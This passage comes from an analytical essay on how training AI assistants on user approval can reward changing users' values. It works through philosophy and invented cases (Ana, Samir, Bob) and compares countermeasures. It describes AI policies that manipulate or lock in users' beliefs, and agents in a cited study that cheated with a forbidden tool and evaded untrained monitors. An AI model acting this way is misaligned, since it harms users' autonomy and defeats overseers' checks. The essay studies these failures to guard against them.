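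Railton's account already contains a partial reply. He asks what an informed person would want their less informed self to want, if they were about to be in that self's position, rather than what they would want for themselves. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and longs for milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie, who might not be thirsty at all, would want the real Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead.

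This helps because the informed self can take the original person's needs and circumstances into account, even where their own differ. But the informed self still has to judge what is good for that person, and becoming informed may have changed how they judge. Sobel worried that a self with vastly greater knowledge might regard the ordinary person's life as hardly worth living, much as a healthy person might regard life after a severe brain injury.

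Railton's device yields a clear result for policy D. Once Ana knows that the course isn't accredited, she would want her earlier self to avoid it. The device is less useful under policy C, where the AI persuades her that paid work does not matter, because asking her to advise her earlier self would not undo the persuasion. If a developer asks Ana what she would want for her earlier self, she may say that she would want that self to stop caring about work sooner.

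Supporters of full-information accounts can also require less information. To decide whether to take a course, Ana needs to know its price, whether hospitals accept it and perhaps how other students fared, but she does not need to live a hundred lives. The objections from Velleman, Sobel and Rosati are much weaker when a few facts settle the question and the person can learn them without changing much. They matter more when a person can learn how something turns out only by living through it.

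### Experiences that teach and experiences that change

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) distinguishes two ways an experience can transform someone. The experience can teach them something they couldn't have learned otherwise, such as what durian tastes like. It can also change what they care about and how they see themselves. Paul argues that becoming a parent often does both. Before having a child, people can't know what it will be like for them, and afterwards they may judge it by different priorities.

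In one of her imaginary cases, a person can choose to become a vampire. All their friends have already done it and sincerely say it is wonderful, but they are judging the life by vampires' preferences, which the person does not yet have. More reports would show more precisely how satisfied vampires are, but not whether the life is good by the person's present standards.

Critics have replied that people can still make such choices sensibly. A person considering parenthood can look at how similar people fared, ask friends they trust, or decide on grounds that have little to do with how parenthood feels, such as a wish to continue a family. These replies help with deciding whether to have a child, but they help less with interpreting a rating given afterwards, because a new parent's satisfaction may reflect both what they discovered and how they changed.

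Carroll and colleagues' θ combines beliefs with preferences. They argue that separating changes in belief from changes in preference requires a normative stance, a view about how people ought to judge. A case they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the difficulty. In it, a character named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. An AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then come to dislike the life.

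Derek's later opinion may correct an earlier mistake about what a poet's life involves. Or the life may have worn him down until he lost an ambition he had been right to have. People who think an ambition is worth having only if it survives experience will tend to see this as learning, while those who think achievement can be worth an unhappy life may say Derek has only changed his standards. More detailed records of his days might narrow the disagreement about what happened, but they wouldn't settle how much his unhappiness should count.

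### Which outcomes can an unchanged person judge?

There is little need for such a stance when the person has said beforehand what would count as success and someone else can check it. In Liang and colleagues' shop, for example, the developer can check whether the television has 8K resolution without asking the buyer for a general opinion of the service, which also leaves less room for hindsight and outcome bias. But a chatbot that correctly guesses that a television has 8K scores as well as one that checked, so the developer needs many cases to tell them apart.

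Many decisions have some parts of this kind and others that are harder to judge. Ana can check whether hospitals accept a certificate, and her answer would be the same before and after the course. Whether she was right to return to nursing depends partly on what she comes to value in the work. A person who starts a diet can decide in advance to judge it by their blood pressure. But after a year their tastes may have adapted, and they may rate the food much higher than they would have at the start. A single rating would combine the blood pressure with the change in taste, so asking about them separately would be better.

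The separation works least well when living through the outcome changes the aim it was meant to serve. Suppose an honest adviser suggests that Ana try teaching while she looks for a route back to nursing. She does, becomes absorbed in her pupils' progress and no longer wants to nurse. A developer could have described this future to her at the start, including the hours, the pay and the fact that she would be happy. She could have rated it, but without knowing what the work would come to mean to her. She learned that through teaching, which also changed the criteria she judges by. Parenthood raises the same difficulty, often more strongly. In such cases, V(θ0, seen) is at best an estimate made from a description, because nobody can live through the outcome and still judge it entirely as they did before.

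## When is the changed person the better judge?

Teaching changed what Ana wanted, and many people would trust her later opinion of the adviser more than her earlier one. A lot of help works by changing what people want. Kanwal and Tran trace the idea back to Aristotle, who thought that moral education should train people's desires through habit. They add that public health programmes treat the wish to smoke as something to change, because addiction and misinformation helped create it. Someone addicted to a drug might give a clinic that takes it away the lowest possible rating at the time and the highest a year later, and few people would think the first rating was fairer.

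A developer who always used the original criteria would therefore get some cases badly wrong. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie approves of some unhealthy patterns of thought at first, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would later have questioned them.

The original criteria, θ0, are only what a person wanted when they first used the AI. They may have been ill then, or someone else may already have manipulated them. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his criteria. The best policy by those criteria is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob for new criteria every few months might not end it, because he would keep requesting conspiracy theories.

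### Samir and the therapy assistant

This case and its numbers are invented. Company makes Samir anxious, so he rarely leaves his flat, and he believes he doesn't need other people much. He asks an AI therapy assistant for help with his anxiety. Under policy T, the assistant leads him over several months through small, uncomfortable outings, first to a shop, then to a café and finally to a weekly chess club. He begins to enjoy company and to want more of it. Under the alternative, the assistant leaves things alone and Samir carries on as before.

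| Ratings with the outcome known | Policy T | Leaving things alone |
|---|---|---|
| Samir's original criteria | 3 | 5 |
| Samir's criteria after policy T | 9 | 5 |

The 3 is a fully informed rating. Someone could have told Samir at the start how the outings would go, and that he would end up liking the chess club, and he would still have thought the months of discomfort too high a price for company he didn't want. (Some of his later enthusiasm may be learning rather than change, in Paul's terms, since he could hardly have known what the club would be like for him.)

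Training an assistant on the two sets of criteria would push it in opposite directions. With β = 1 in the preference formula, an evaluator using Samir's original criteria would prefer leaving him alone 88 per cent of the time, while one using his later criteria would prefer policy T 98 per cent of the time.

The evaluator effect is 9 − 3 = +6, compared with +8 when policy C persuaded Ana that paid work doesn't matter. In both cases an AI changed someone who would have objected beforehand and was pleased afterwards. But many readers will side with the later Samir and the earlier Ana. If they are right, something other than the pattern of ratings must explain why.

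### Being glad afterwards

People often decide what to do by asking whether they will be glad later. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) examines when this is a good way to decide. One evening she was choosing between working on a paper and going to a film. She realised that the next day she would be glad to have worked, and she thinks this was a good reason to work.

Harman contrasts this with a fourteen-year-old who is considering having a baby. The girl can predict that she would love the child and would never wish she had waited. Harman thinks the girl should wait anyway, because her life would go much better if she did. If she waits and has a different child in her twenties, she will be glad about that too.

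The reasoning seems to depend on a principle that Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Roughly, if you reasonably expect that you will later have a reasonable preference for something, and that you won't be worse at judging it by then, you should prefer it now. A similar principle is plausible for beliefs, because the aim in forming beliefs is always truth, so a better-informed later self is a kind of expert. Harman argues that the principle fails for desires because what it is reasonable to want depends partly on whom you love, and that changes. The young mother is right to be glad that her child exists, even if she knows that waiting would have been better for her. Before the child existed, she had no such attachment to justify preferring not to wait.

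A changed person's approval can therefore be sincere, reasonable and well informed, and still be a poor guide to what someone should have done. This weakens the case for relying on the later Samir as well as the later Ana. Harman lists several things that should make us distrust expected gladness:

- the gladness would be unreasonable, as when a drug makes someone happy with terrible choices;
- it would come from misleading evidence;
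- it would come from love for someone or attachment to them;
- it would come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

The last might apply to Samir, who may no longer be able to imagine wanting his old life.

Someone's strong approval of a choice also doesn't prove that it was the better one. In another of Harman's examples, Mary has four children and can barely support them. A fifth child would leave all of them much worse off. If she has no more children, she will be mildly glad that she was prudent, but if she has a fifth, she will love it and find the thought of its not existing unbearable. She would therefore be much happier about having made the worse choice. Samir's 9 could likewise reflect how much he has come to love the club, without showing that joining was the better choice.

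Harman still thinks that expected gladness is usually good evidence. When she works on her paper, she is glad because things go better, so her gladness indicates that she chose well. An AI trained on later approval can weaken that connection, because it may find ways to make people glad that don't depend on things going better.

### Weighing earlier and later selves

Lawyers and policymakers face this problem when they steer people's choices. One common standard is whether a policy makes people better off "as judged by themselves". Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue in *As Judged by Themselves* that this standard has no single answer for choices that transform the chooser, since people might be happy with whichever option they took. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes a critic's reply to one of Sunstein's examples, a patient called Thomas who will be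 happy with his decision whether his doctor steers him towards an operation or away from it, so either way one could say the doctor has made him better off as judged by himself.

Samir is in the same position as Thomas. After policy T, he prefers it to having been left alone, by 9 to 5. If the assistant leaves him alone, he prefers that to policy T, by 5 to 3. Paul and Sunstein suggest that a measure of welfare might decide such cases, but they see serious difficulties in comparing very different lives on one scale.

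Another possibility is to give every self some say. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, proposes that we think of a person as something like a company made up of their past, present and future selves, with the present self as its chief executive. The present self should use its own beliefs about what will happen, but it should average the values of all the selves, giving some of them more weight than others. With one earlier and one later self and a known outcome, the value of an option becomes

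α × (rating by the original criteria) + (1 − α) × (rating by the criteria the option leaves the person with)

where α is the weight of the original self. For Samir, policy T is worth 3α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 6α, and leaving him alone is worth 5. Policy T is therefore better as long as α is below two thirds. For Ana, policy C is worth 10 − 8α and the honest policy H is worth 7, so C is better only if α is below three eighths.

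With equal weights, T beats leaving Samir alone by 6 to 5, and C loses to H by 7 to 6. These are the verdicts that many people would want, but they depend on the alternatives. If Ana's slower route back to nursing had been worth 5 to her instead of 7, policy C would have won, although the AI would have persuaded her in exactly the same way. (Requiring both selves to approve would avoid weights altogether, but it would rule out policy T.)

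Pettigrew argues that a self should get more weight if it is closely connected to the present one, for example through shared memories, beliefs and values, or because one has benefited from the other's sacrifices. On this view, the more an AI changes someone's values, the less the changed person's approval should count. That would limit the gain from a policy like C. But it would also give less weight to people who have recovered from an addiction. Their values may have changed as much as Ana's, yet they seem to deserve more say.

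Pettigrew disagrees with Harman even about the ordinary case. He thinks that what matters about the future is how each future self would rate the life it actually gets. Being glad you did something means preferring the life you got to the one you missed, judging both by the values you have now, and he considers that the wrong comparison.

Pettigrew illustrates this with two imaginary menus. The first comes with a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet, and love chocolate ice cream even more, but then you get the sorbet. The second comes with a pill that makes you hate both, but hate chocolate ice cream slightly less, and then you get the ice cream. Whichever menu you choose, you'll prefer chocolate ice cream to lemon sorbet. Pettigrew says you should obviously choose the first, because you will love what you eat.

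That seems right for desserts, where nobody has much reason to mind a change of taste. But a developer who trains on later ratings makes the same comparison that Pettigrew recommends for future selves, scoring each policy by the criteria it produces. An assistant that could make its users love whatever it served would score very highly. Pettigrew's theory has a safeguard that later ratings lack, because it also includes the present self's values in the average.

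An improvement in a person's judgment can also lower their later ratings. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, wants to write a novel that would meet her present standards, but writing it would raise those standards so far that the finished book would disappoint her. A good AI writing tutor might have the same effect on a student, who would then rate the past year's work poorly. The changed student may well be the better judge of the writing, but a developer who trained on that rating would discourage the AI from teaching people to see the faults in their own work.

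### The same mathematics, two stories

Suppose the assistant belongs to a secretive sect and leads Samir by the same small steps to the sect's weekly meetings instead of a chess club. He comes to love the meetings and wants more of them. This scores 3 by his original criteria and 9 by his later ones, and being left alone scores 5 by both. The chance that each action changes him is also the same as in the chess club case.

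This story and the original one are identical in the formal model, so any rule that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and ratings must give both the same verdict. If the chess club is welcome and the sect is not, every such rule gets at least one of them wrong. Carroll and colleagues give the examples of Bob and the tired woman, which also differ only in the story. They conclude that the formal structure may not be enough to identify the right objective.

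A richer model could separate the two stories by recording, for example, whether the AI lied or whether Samir could easily leave. Carroll and colleagues also suggest letting people rate a change in themselves directly, which their present model allows only indirectly. A person could then express a wish to change, like that of Pettigrew's character Giang, who values seriousness but would like to value it a little less.

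Someone still has to decide which details belong in the model and how much each should count. Mathematics can show what each set of criteria would reward, but not which set to choose. Rating the change itself would also raise the original question again, because Samir might object to the change beforehand and welcome it afterwards.

### How did the change come about?

The missing difference may lie in how the change came about. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, using the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. The fox's wants adjust to what is available without any decision to change them. Elster contrasted this with people who deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. Policy C resembles the fable, except that Ana could have reached the grapes by a slower route, and the AI persuaded her they were sour.

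A developer could test this by offering Ana a nursing post. If her old wish returned at once, her contentment had probably depended on believing that she couldn't become a nurse. But people also adapt in ways that deserve respect. Someone who can no longer walk may come to care more about music than about hiking, without any self-deception. Harman mentions that the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes rejects the view that deaf people who are glad to be deaf merely have adaptive preferences. Harman agrees that such gladness need not be misguided, but she also claims that hearing is still better, which is contested.

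In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann argues more generally that changes in values can be legitimate or illegitimate, and that AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate kind nor prevent the legitimate kind. In her view, legitimacy depends on how the change happens, not on which values result. She gives the example of a man who suspects he is missing something in jazz and keeps listening until he loves it. She contrasts him with a woman whose cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make her love jazz. Both end up with the same harmless taste, but only the man directed the process and could have stopped it.

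This suggests a test of whether the person could have resisted. Samir passes if he was free to refuse each outing. But freedom to stop gives little protection to someone who doesn't want to stop. A man might talk to a chatbot every evening for a year, free to close the app, and slowly lose interest in all his friends because each conversation is more pleasant than calling one of them. The test can also reject welcome changes. A patient might ask a clinic to lock away their phone and keys for the first two weeks of treatment so that they can't give up when the craving is worst.

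A stricter requirement is that the change come through reasons and true beliefs. This would exclude lies and most conspiracy theories, but it would still let an AI wear down Ana's ambition by telling her many true stories about exhausted nurses and leaving out equally true ones about happy nurses. It would also count against policy T, which works mainly by getting Samir used to company. The love of books that children develop because someone reads to them every night would fail the requirement too.

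The developer could instead tell people exactly how the AI changed them and see whether they keep their new values. Ana might be furious to learn that the AI had chosen its stories to make her give up. But a thorough change can also alter how a person feels about having been changed. Bob, as a committed conspiracy theorist, might thank the AI for opening his eyes. The explanation would also undo some good changes. For example, a nervous speaker might gain real confidence from a coach's exaggerated praise, then lose it on learning that the praise was exaggerated.

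The remaining test is whether training favoured the change because it raises approval. This test has clear counterexamples as a way to tell whether a change is good. A developer who trained a therapy assistant on patients' later ratings might well arrive at policy T, and Samir would be no worse off because the policy was found that way. A shopping assistant trained only on sales might make people more materialistic, and that change would not be welcome just because training hadn't selected for approval.

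The test is more useful for deciding how much a rating proves. Suppose an AI could change people in 100 ways, 10 of which would leave them better off by a standard everyone accepts. Suppose also that people would be glad afterwards about 9 of those 10 changes and 9 of the other 90. Training on later approval would favour all 18 changes that people were glad about, but only half of them would leave people better off. Nobody could tell from the ratings which half that was, because people would be glad about all 18.

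Now suppose a clinician chooses changes on other evidence, and half of them are good. If patients are again glad about 90 per cent of the good changes and 10 per cent of the others, then 90 per cent of the changes they are glad about will be good. The patients' gladness is evidence here because the clinician did not use it to choose the changes.

This may explain why it seems reasonable to trust Samir more than Ana. Gradual exposure to a feared situation is a standard treatment for anxiety, and therapists have reasons to use it besides patients' later enthusiasm. They could check whether Samir has fewer panic attacks or can now visit a doctor when he needs one. He would have counted both as benefits even at the start. Under policy C, nothing that Ana originally wanted has improved, so her approval is the only evidence in the policy's favour.

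## Which designs show the outcome to an evaluator the AI has not changed?

Ana gave policy C a 10, but the AI had shaped both the outcome and the standards by which she judged it. A developer could instead show the outcome to an evaluator the AI has not changed. That could mean judging the outcome by what Ana said she wanted at the start, asking someone else to rate it, building a model of the earlier Ana, or estimating what she would want by now if she had never used the AI.

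### Scoring the outcome against goals recorded beforehand

The simplest procedure is to ask people before the first conversation what they want, store the answer and check the outcome against it later. Ana would write that she wants a paid nursing post. After a year, the developer would check whether she has one. Nobody asks whether she is pleased, so the AI gains nothing by persuading her to be pleased.

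In the formal model of Carroll and colleagues, this is close to an objective called initial reward, which scores every step by the criteria the person held at the start:

initial reward = sum of R_{θ_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

In Ana's case, the honest policy (H) scores 7, while the lie (D) and the change of heart (C) score 2 each, so training favours honesty. Under Samir's original criteria, the gradual therapy that ends at the chess club (T) scores 3 and leaving him alone scores 5, so training would favour an assistant that never takes him out.

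A short list of goals can rank policies differently from the full initial-reward objective, because the list leaves things out. Samir asked for help with anxiety. If the developer recorded only that request and counted his panic attacks, policy T would probably score best. But that count ignores the months of discomfort that made him give T a 3. Leaving things out of the record can allow a welcome change, but it could equally allow a harmful one.

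Even a complete record of Samir's criteria would leave the AI some reason to influence him. The AI could no longer gain by changing how he rates it, but his wants also affect what he does, which affects the score. An AI scored by someone's old criteria can therefore gain by keeping that person from changing. In the extreme case, Bob's lock-in, the AI keeps converting him back to conspiracy theories.

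Carroll and colleagues describe a milder example, based on the cooking video game Overcooked, in which a person and a robot make soup together. The person likes serving finished dishes and doesn't care for carrying onions, but doing either task makes them enjoy it more. They wander to the far side of the kitchen and notice that they could carry an onion back with almost no effort, which would help the team's score. Doing so would make them start to like carrying onions and want to divide the work differently, so they would serve fewer dishes. That outcome is worse by their original preferences, so the robot does best by blocking them before they can pick up the onion.

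Optimizing the same objective can also push people away from the criteria it is meant to serve. By the original criteria of Derek, the would-be poet, his AI assistant should get him writing and keep him at it, even though he will come to dislike the life. Once he does, each step scores −10 by his new criteria, but the objective doesn't include those scores. The assistant's best course under the objective would be the same if each step scored −1,000, so Carroll and colleagues conclude that serving someone's initial criteria can be arbitrarily bad for the person they become.

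In the poet's case, the change is a by-product of getting what he asked for, but changing someone can also be the AI's method of meeting his request. In another of their examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. An AI can make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks two, as he originally wanted, and a developer who recorded "drink two units a day" would count this as a success. The outcome scores 0 by his original criteria, compared with −1 if the AI does nothing, but −5 by his new criteria, which include the anxiety and the disappointment of missing the new target.

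Recording new goals every few months would limit this damage, since Derek could say that he wants to stop. But the new record would also include any goals the AI had changed since the last one, so frequent updates give the AI more opportunities to benefit from changing people. A developer who rarely updates the record risks holding people to wishes they have outgrown.

The shopping study by Liang and colleagues, which used fixed requirements, comes closest to testing this design on people. But it was too short for anyone to outgrow a requirement, so it could not have detected lock-in.

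### Asking someone who never had the conversation

A developer can also show the outcome to a separate evaluator, who gets a note of what the user wanted and an account of what happened, and rates the AI on the user's behalf. The AI has never talked to the evaluator about the case, so it can't have flattered them, won their affection or persuaded them of anything.

It can still reach them through the note. Suppose the evaluator faithfully applies whatever wishes the note contains. The ratings then depend on when the user wrote it:

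| User wrote the note | Ana: H (honest) | Ana: D (deceptive) | Ana: C (changing) | Samir: T (therapy) | Samir: left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the interaction | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| After the interaction | 7 | 2 | 10 | 9 | 5 |

If the separate evaluator works from a note Ana wrote before the AI changed her, it reaches the same verdicts as her original criteria, including the unwelcome one about therapy. If she writes the note afterwards, she reports that she never really needed a job, and the evaluator rewards the AI by her new standards. In that case, a separate evaluator helps only against attachment, which might raise Ana's own rating without appearing in her account of what she wants.

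The evaluator could see both notes. They would then know that Ana and Samir had each changed their minds, and would have to decide which version of each person to believe. This at least makes it possible to approve of Samir's therapy and reject the change in Ana. For example, a developer might tell evaluators to accept a change only if something the user originally wanted has also improved. Policy T would pass this test because Samir can now visit a doctor when he needs one, but policy C would fail.

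Evaluators would bring their own views, whatever their instructions. Someone who thinks everybody should work will mark down even a well-considered decision to stop working. If many evaluators share that opinion, the AI will learn to keep people in jobs. An outsider also lacks some of what the user knows. They can read that a diet lowered the user's blood pressure, but they won't know how miserable the dinners were unless the user tells them, which the user can only do afterwards.

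### Should the evaluator read the conversation?

Withholding the transcript protects the evaluator from the AI's persuasion, but it also hides any misconduct that doesn't show in the outcome. If the AI lies to Ana about accreditation and a hospital short of staff hires her anyway, an evaluator who sees only her wishes and her new job will reward the lie. This matters less over many users, because most people who believed the lie would end up without a job. But some lies rarely do the user any visible harm.

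In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when evaluators judge mainly by results, meaning the finished task, such as a correct answer, rather than what later happens to a user. In one test, small language models answered factual questions by searching, but could also use a forbidden tool that gave them the correct answers. After ordinary reinforcement learning on results, the models used the forbidden tool on more than 99 per cent of questions.

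Their remedy gives the evaluating side more to read. A second model, the monitor, sees the full record of what the agent did and tries to expose deception. A third model, the verifier, checks the monitor's accusation and produces a score V, which is positive if the accusation is sound and negative if it is not. The payoffs are

agent's payoff = reward for the visible result − λV

monitor's payoff = V

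where λ sets the size of the penalty. In practice, the researchers penalised the agent only when V was positive, so that a false accusation cost only the monitor. Both the agent and the monitor keep training, but the verifier stays fixed.

In the search test, training the monitor along with the agent reduced use of the forbidden tool to 0.0 per cent for all three models. A monitor that did not train with the agent was far less reliable. With one such monitor, the rate was between 37 and 100 per cent, depending on the model, because agents found wordings the monitor missed and training reinforced them. A monitor trained with the agent also worked when it was smaller than the agent.

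This is evidence against relying on results alone, but it doesn't test the kind of separate evaluator needed in Ana's case. All the evaluators in training were models, and there was no user whose wishes could change. A monitor that looks for deception would also be unlikely to catch Policy C, since the AI told Ana the truth about the course and might have persuaded her about work without lying.

The method's requirement for evidence may still help with the dilemma about the transcript. The monitor has to name the behaviour, quote evidence from the record and explain how the two are connected. A text search confirms that the quoted words exist, and the verifier then judges whether they support the charge. When Li and colleagues removed the text search, the verifier approved about half of the claims it should have rejected, compared with about 2 per cent in the full version, and the agent went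 back to cheating.

A developer could divide the work in a similar way. One evaluator would read the conversation and report only misconduct they could support with a quotation. Another would rate the outcome using the user's earlier wishes and any confirmed misconduct. A charming transcript would be less likely to improve the rating. None of these studies has tried this arrangement, and it would cost roughly twice as much as asking one person.

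### Simulating the user's original judgement

A stranger may misunderstand what Ana wanted, and her own list of goals may be too short. A developer could instead build a model of how she would have judged the outcome. The procedure would be:

1. Before the interaction, describe a range of possible futures to Ana and record how she rates them.
2. Fit a model that predicts her ratings, and then freeze it.
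3. After the interaction, observe the outcome or simulate it.
4. Ask the frozen model how the original Ana would rate that outcome, and train the AI on the answer.

Unlike a list of goals, the model can judge outcomes that Ana didn't think of. Because it is frozen, nothing the AI later says to her can alter it. If the model is accurate, it gives the same ratings as the original criteria, so it favours honesty with Ana and leaves Samir at home. But even an accurate model would send Derek to write poems, because the objective is still initial reward.

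The model will also make mistakes, some of which come from its data. Carroll and colleagues point out that methods for learning what people want also pick up their biases, passing moods and mistaken beliefs. Such a method may infer a real preference for clickbait from someone's clicks, or a wish to lose from a beginner's chess moves. Correcting for this would require knowing how people err, and Carroll and colleagues cite earlier work showing that people's biases cannot, in general, be learned from their behaviour. Asking Ana to rate written futures avoids some of these problems, but she may misjudge what a future would be like, and the model will have to guess about futures unlike any she rated.

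Errors of this kind do more damage than errors in the simulated outcome. A simulator that never sees the conversation makes mistakes that the AI's words can't affect. But the AI's advice affects which future Ana ends up in, and so which future the user model has to judge. Training can therefore push the AI towards advice that leads to futures the user model overrates.

As a rough illustration, suppose training tries 100 policies, each really worth 6 to the original Ana, and the user model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point. The highest predicted rating will be about 8.5 on average, although the policy that receives it is still worth only 6. With 10,000 policies, the highest predicted rating will average about 9.8. An honest policy that the model correctly rates at 7 will then lose to the policy the model overrates most, which is worse for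 Ana.

Real errors are likely to follow patterns, which makes them easier to exploit. Suppose the user model has learned from Ana's answers that she prefers futures where she is calm and content, because in the futures she rated, contentment usually came with a good job. Policy C produces great contentment and no job. If the model's training data included no examples of contentment without a good job, it might rate policy C an 8, and policy C would win again, even though the AI had no influence over the original ratings.

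The developer could look for such cases by describing the highest-scoring outcomes to new users who resemble the original Ana and haven't yet talked with the AI. If these users rate the outcomes much lower than the model does, the model needs correcting. This works only while the developer can find such people, and it brings back the cost of asking humans.

Liang and colleagues checked a simulated evaluator against people. The evaluator played a generic customer with one stated requirement. The researchers leave models of individual users, with their own preferences and tolerance for risk, to future work. They also did not check whether a trained chatbot had learned to reach certain outcomes because the evaluator overrated them.

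### Judging by the criteria a person would have had anyway

All the designs that use original criteria treat Ana as if she would never have changed without the AI. But people change anyway. A student who asks an AI for career advice at 18 will probably want different things at 22, with or without it. Carroll and colleagues therefore consider an objective, natural-shifts reward, that scores each step by the criteria the person would have held by then had the AI done nothing:

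natural-shifts reward = sum over steps t and criteria θ of P(θ_t = θ | the AI does nothing) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

The probability is there because nobody knows exactly how a person would have developed. The opinion of each possible version of the person counts in proportion to how likely that version was.

Suppose Samir had a probability p of coming to want company without therapy, perhaps through a friendly neighbour, and would then have judged policy T by the criteria that gave it a 9. If we use the earlier ratings and count only the end result, policy T is worth 3(1 − p) + 9p = 3 + 6p. Leaving him alone is worth 5, so therapy scores higher only if p is more than one third. An AI following this objective would therefore give therapy to people who were likely to recover without it and withhold it from those who most needed it. For Ana, who would have gone on wanting to nurse, honesty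 scores higher, by 7 to 2.

Judging the outcome by the criteria a person would later have had if the AI had done nothing reduces lock-in. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist but would lose interest if left alone, his later, calmer criteria count, and the AI has no reason to convert him back. But what would happen without the AI can be bad too. Bob's friends might have drawn him into the same theories, in which case the objective would reward the AI for joining in. Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing, so the AI still makes him a poet.

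### Estimating what would have happened

No one can observe the same person both with and without the AI. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes an approximation for recommender systems, which choose the videos or articles a user sees. Ideally, the paper would compare a user with someone who could take in everything on offer and choose freely. It instead uses a user who sees a random selection, because a random recommender isn't steering anyone.

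Their method starts from records of what users saw and chose. A neural network estimates a user's current preferences from their history. The researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and train the network until its estimates predict the choices users made. To see how someone would develop under a different recommender, they use the network to estimate the person's preferences, pick a new selection of items, simulate the choice, add it to the history and repeat. To get the natural course, they pick the items at random.

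They then trained recommenders on a sum of three scores with equal weight. Each score measures how engaging the chosen items are, according to the user's current preferences, their initial preferences or their natural ones. A recommender that makes people love whatever it shows them gets a high first score and low second and third scores. With full knowledge of how the simulated users change, the results over ten steps were:

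| Training objective | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term engagement only | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| All three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The simulated users all started with similar tastes, and the engagement-only recommender moved them far from those tastes into one narrow region where they were easy to predict. Its choices were worse than nothing by the preferences the users would otherwise have had. Adding the other two scores largely prevented this but reduced engagement by almost 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call that loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement would notice it. The gains in the last two columns are also less impressive than they look, because the second recommender trained on those scores.

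A real company would not know how its users change, so the researchers repeated the training with the learned network standing in for users. The recommender that optimised all three scores did nearly as well as before, with a true total of 15.52 instead of 16.05. The network was less reliable about the engagement-only recommender, where accuracy matters most because that recommender changed users most. It estimated a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36, though it still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

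The researchers simulated all the users in these experiments and designed them so that a recommender could gain by shifting their tastes. They also acknowledge that real people's preferences depend on beliefs about the world, which may take much more data to model. For a chatbot, even the baseline is unclear. A random reply is gibberish, so it can't serve as the baseline, and someone without the chatbot might have asked a friend, a search engine or a competitor's chatbot, which would also have influenced them. A developer could withhold the assistant from a random group of volunteers and see how they change. That would give a fair estimate of the average natural change, but it wouldn't show how Ana would have changed without the assistant.

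### Why people may still change as a side effect

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) trace the routes through which an action can raise the score. An AI's advice can raise it by improving the person's situation, or by changing the person, who then acts or judges differently. The researchers want training to count only the effect of the first route. They call the part of the world that the AI should not use in this way "delicate", meaning that its proper state is hard to specify and that deliberately manipulating it can easily do harm. People's preferences are a standard example.

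To score an action a, the developer picks a default action and computes

score of a = expected reward if the AI takes a, but the person's criteria develop as they would under the default

Suppose an agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. The path-specific agent computes its score as if the person will stay where they are, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route, because it responds to changes that have happened even though it has no reason to cause them.

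The path-specific rule removes the gain from frightening the man who drinks too little water, because it replaces both the criteria used to judge the result and the criteria he acts on. The developer would compute the score as if he still aimed for two units, in which case he would drink only one. Natural-shifts reward replaces only the criteria used to judge the result, so frightening him still raises the score, since he really does drink more once he is afraid.

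The developer still has to fill in how the criteria would have developed. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways:

- simulate a trusted default policy and see how the person changes under it;
- use a rule for how such people usually change;
- hold the criteria fixed, for example at their initial values.

The frozen user model described above is one way to hold criteria fixed. Simulating a default policy is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulation of people.

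Developers can't measure the missing figure by experiment, except for effects one step ahead. Suppose the AI finds Ana a teaching job, which affects both her income and what she comes to want. To compute the score, the developer needs to know what would happen if the job changed her income but her wants developed as if she had never taken it. No experiment can put a person in that position, so the developer has to rely on a simulation and assumptions that nobody can fully check.

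Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in whatever the system showed them. All three ways of filling in the criteria slowed this drift in users' preferences. They reduced accuracy only a little and added less than 15 per cent to training time. None stopped the drift completely, and even a recommender that chose at random caused some.

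The method only removes the benefit of changing people, so an AI can still change them as a side effect of doing its job well. A recommender that correctly guesses that someone likes football will show them football, which makes them like it more. Similarly, the assistant encourages Derek because his natural criteria favour poetry, and his later unhappiness doesn't affect its score. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive includes side effects, so such an objective can still have one.

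Removing the AI's reward for changing people is therefore enough only if people are what Farquhar and colleagues call stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing them rarely do harm. They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable because people are influenced from many directions, but they add that stability is hard to prove. In experiments, ten minutes with a neutral "thinking partner" briefly shifted people's values, so some caution seems warranted about private conversations with an AI, where no one else is present to counter its influence. A warm and patient assistant might make its users dependent on it even if training did not reward it for their attachment.

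### The designs compared

| Design | Keeps outcome information | Removes the reward for changing the evaluator | Permits welcome change | Tested on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score against goals recorded beforehand | Yes, for the goals on record | Yes, but the AI may still gain by changing what the user does | Only where it serves a recorded goal | Partly: Liang and colleagues' shoppers had a fixed requirement, but no time to change |
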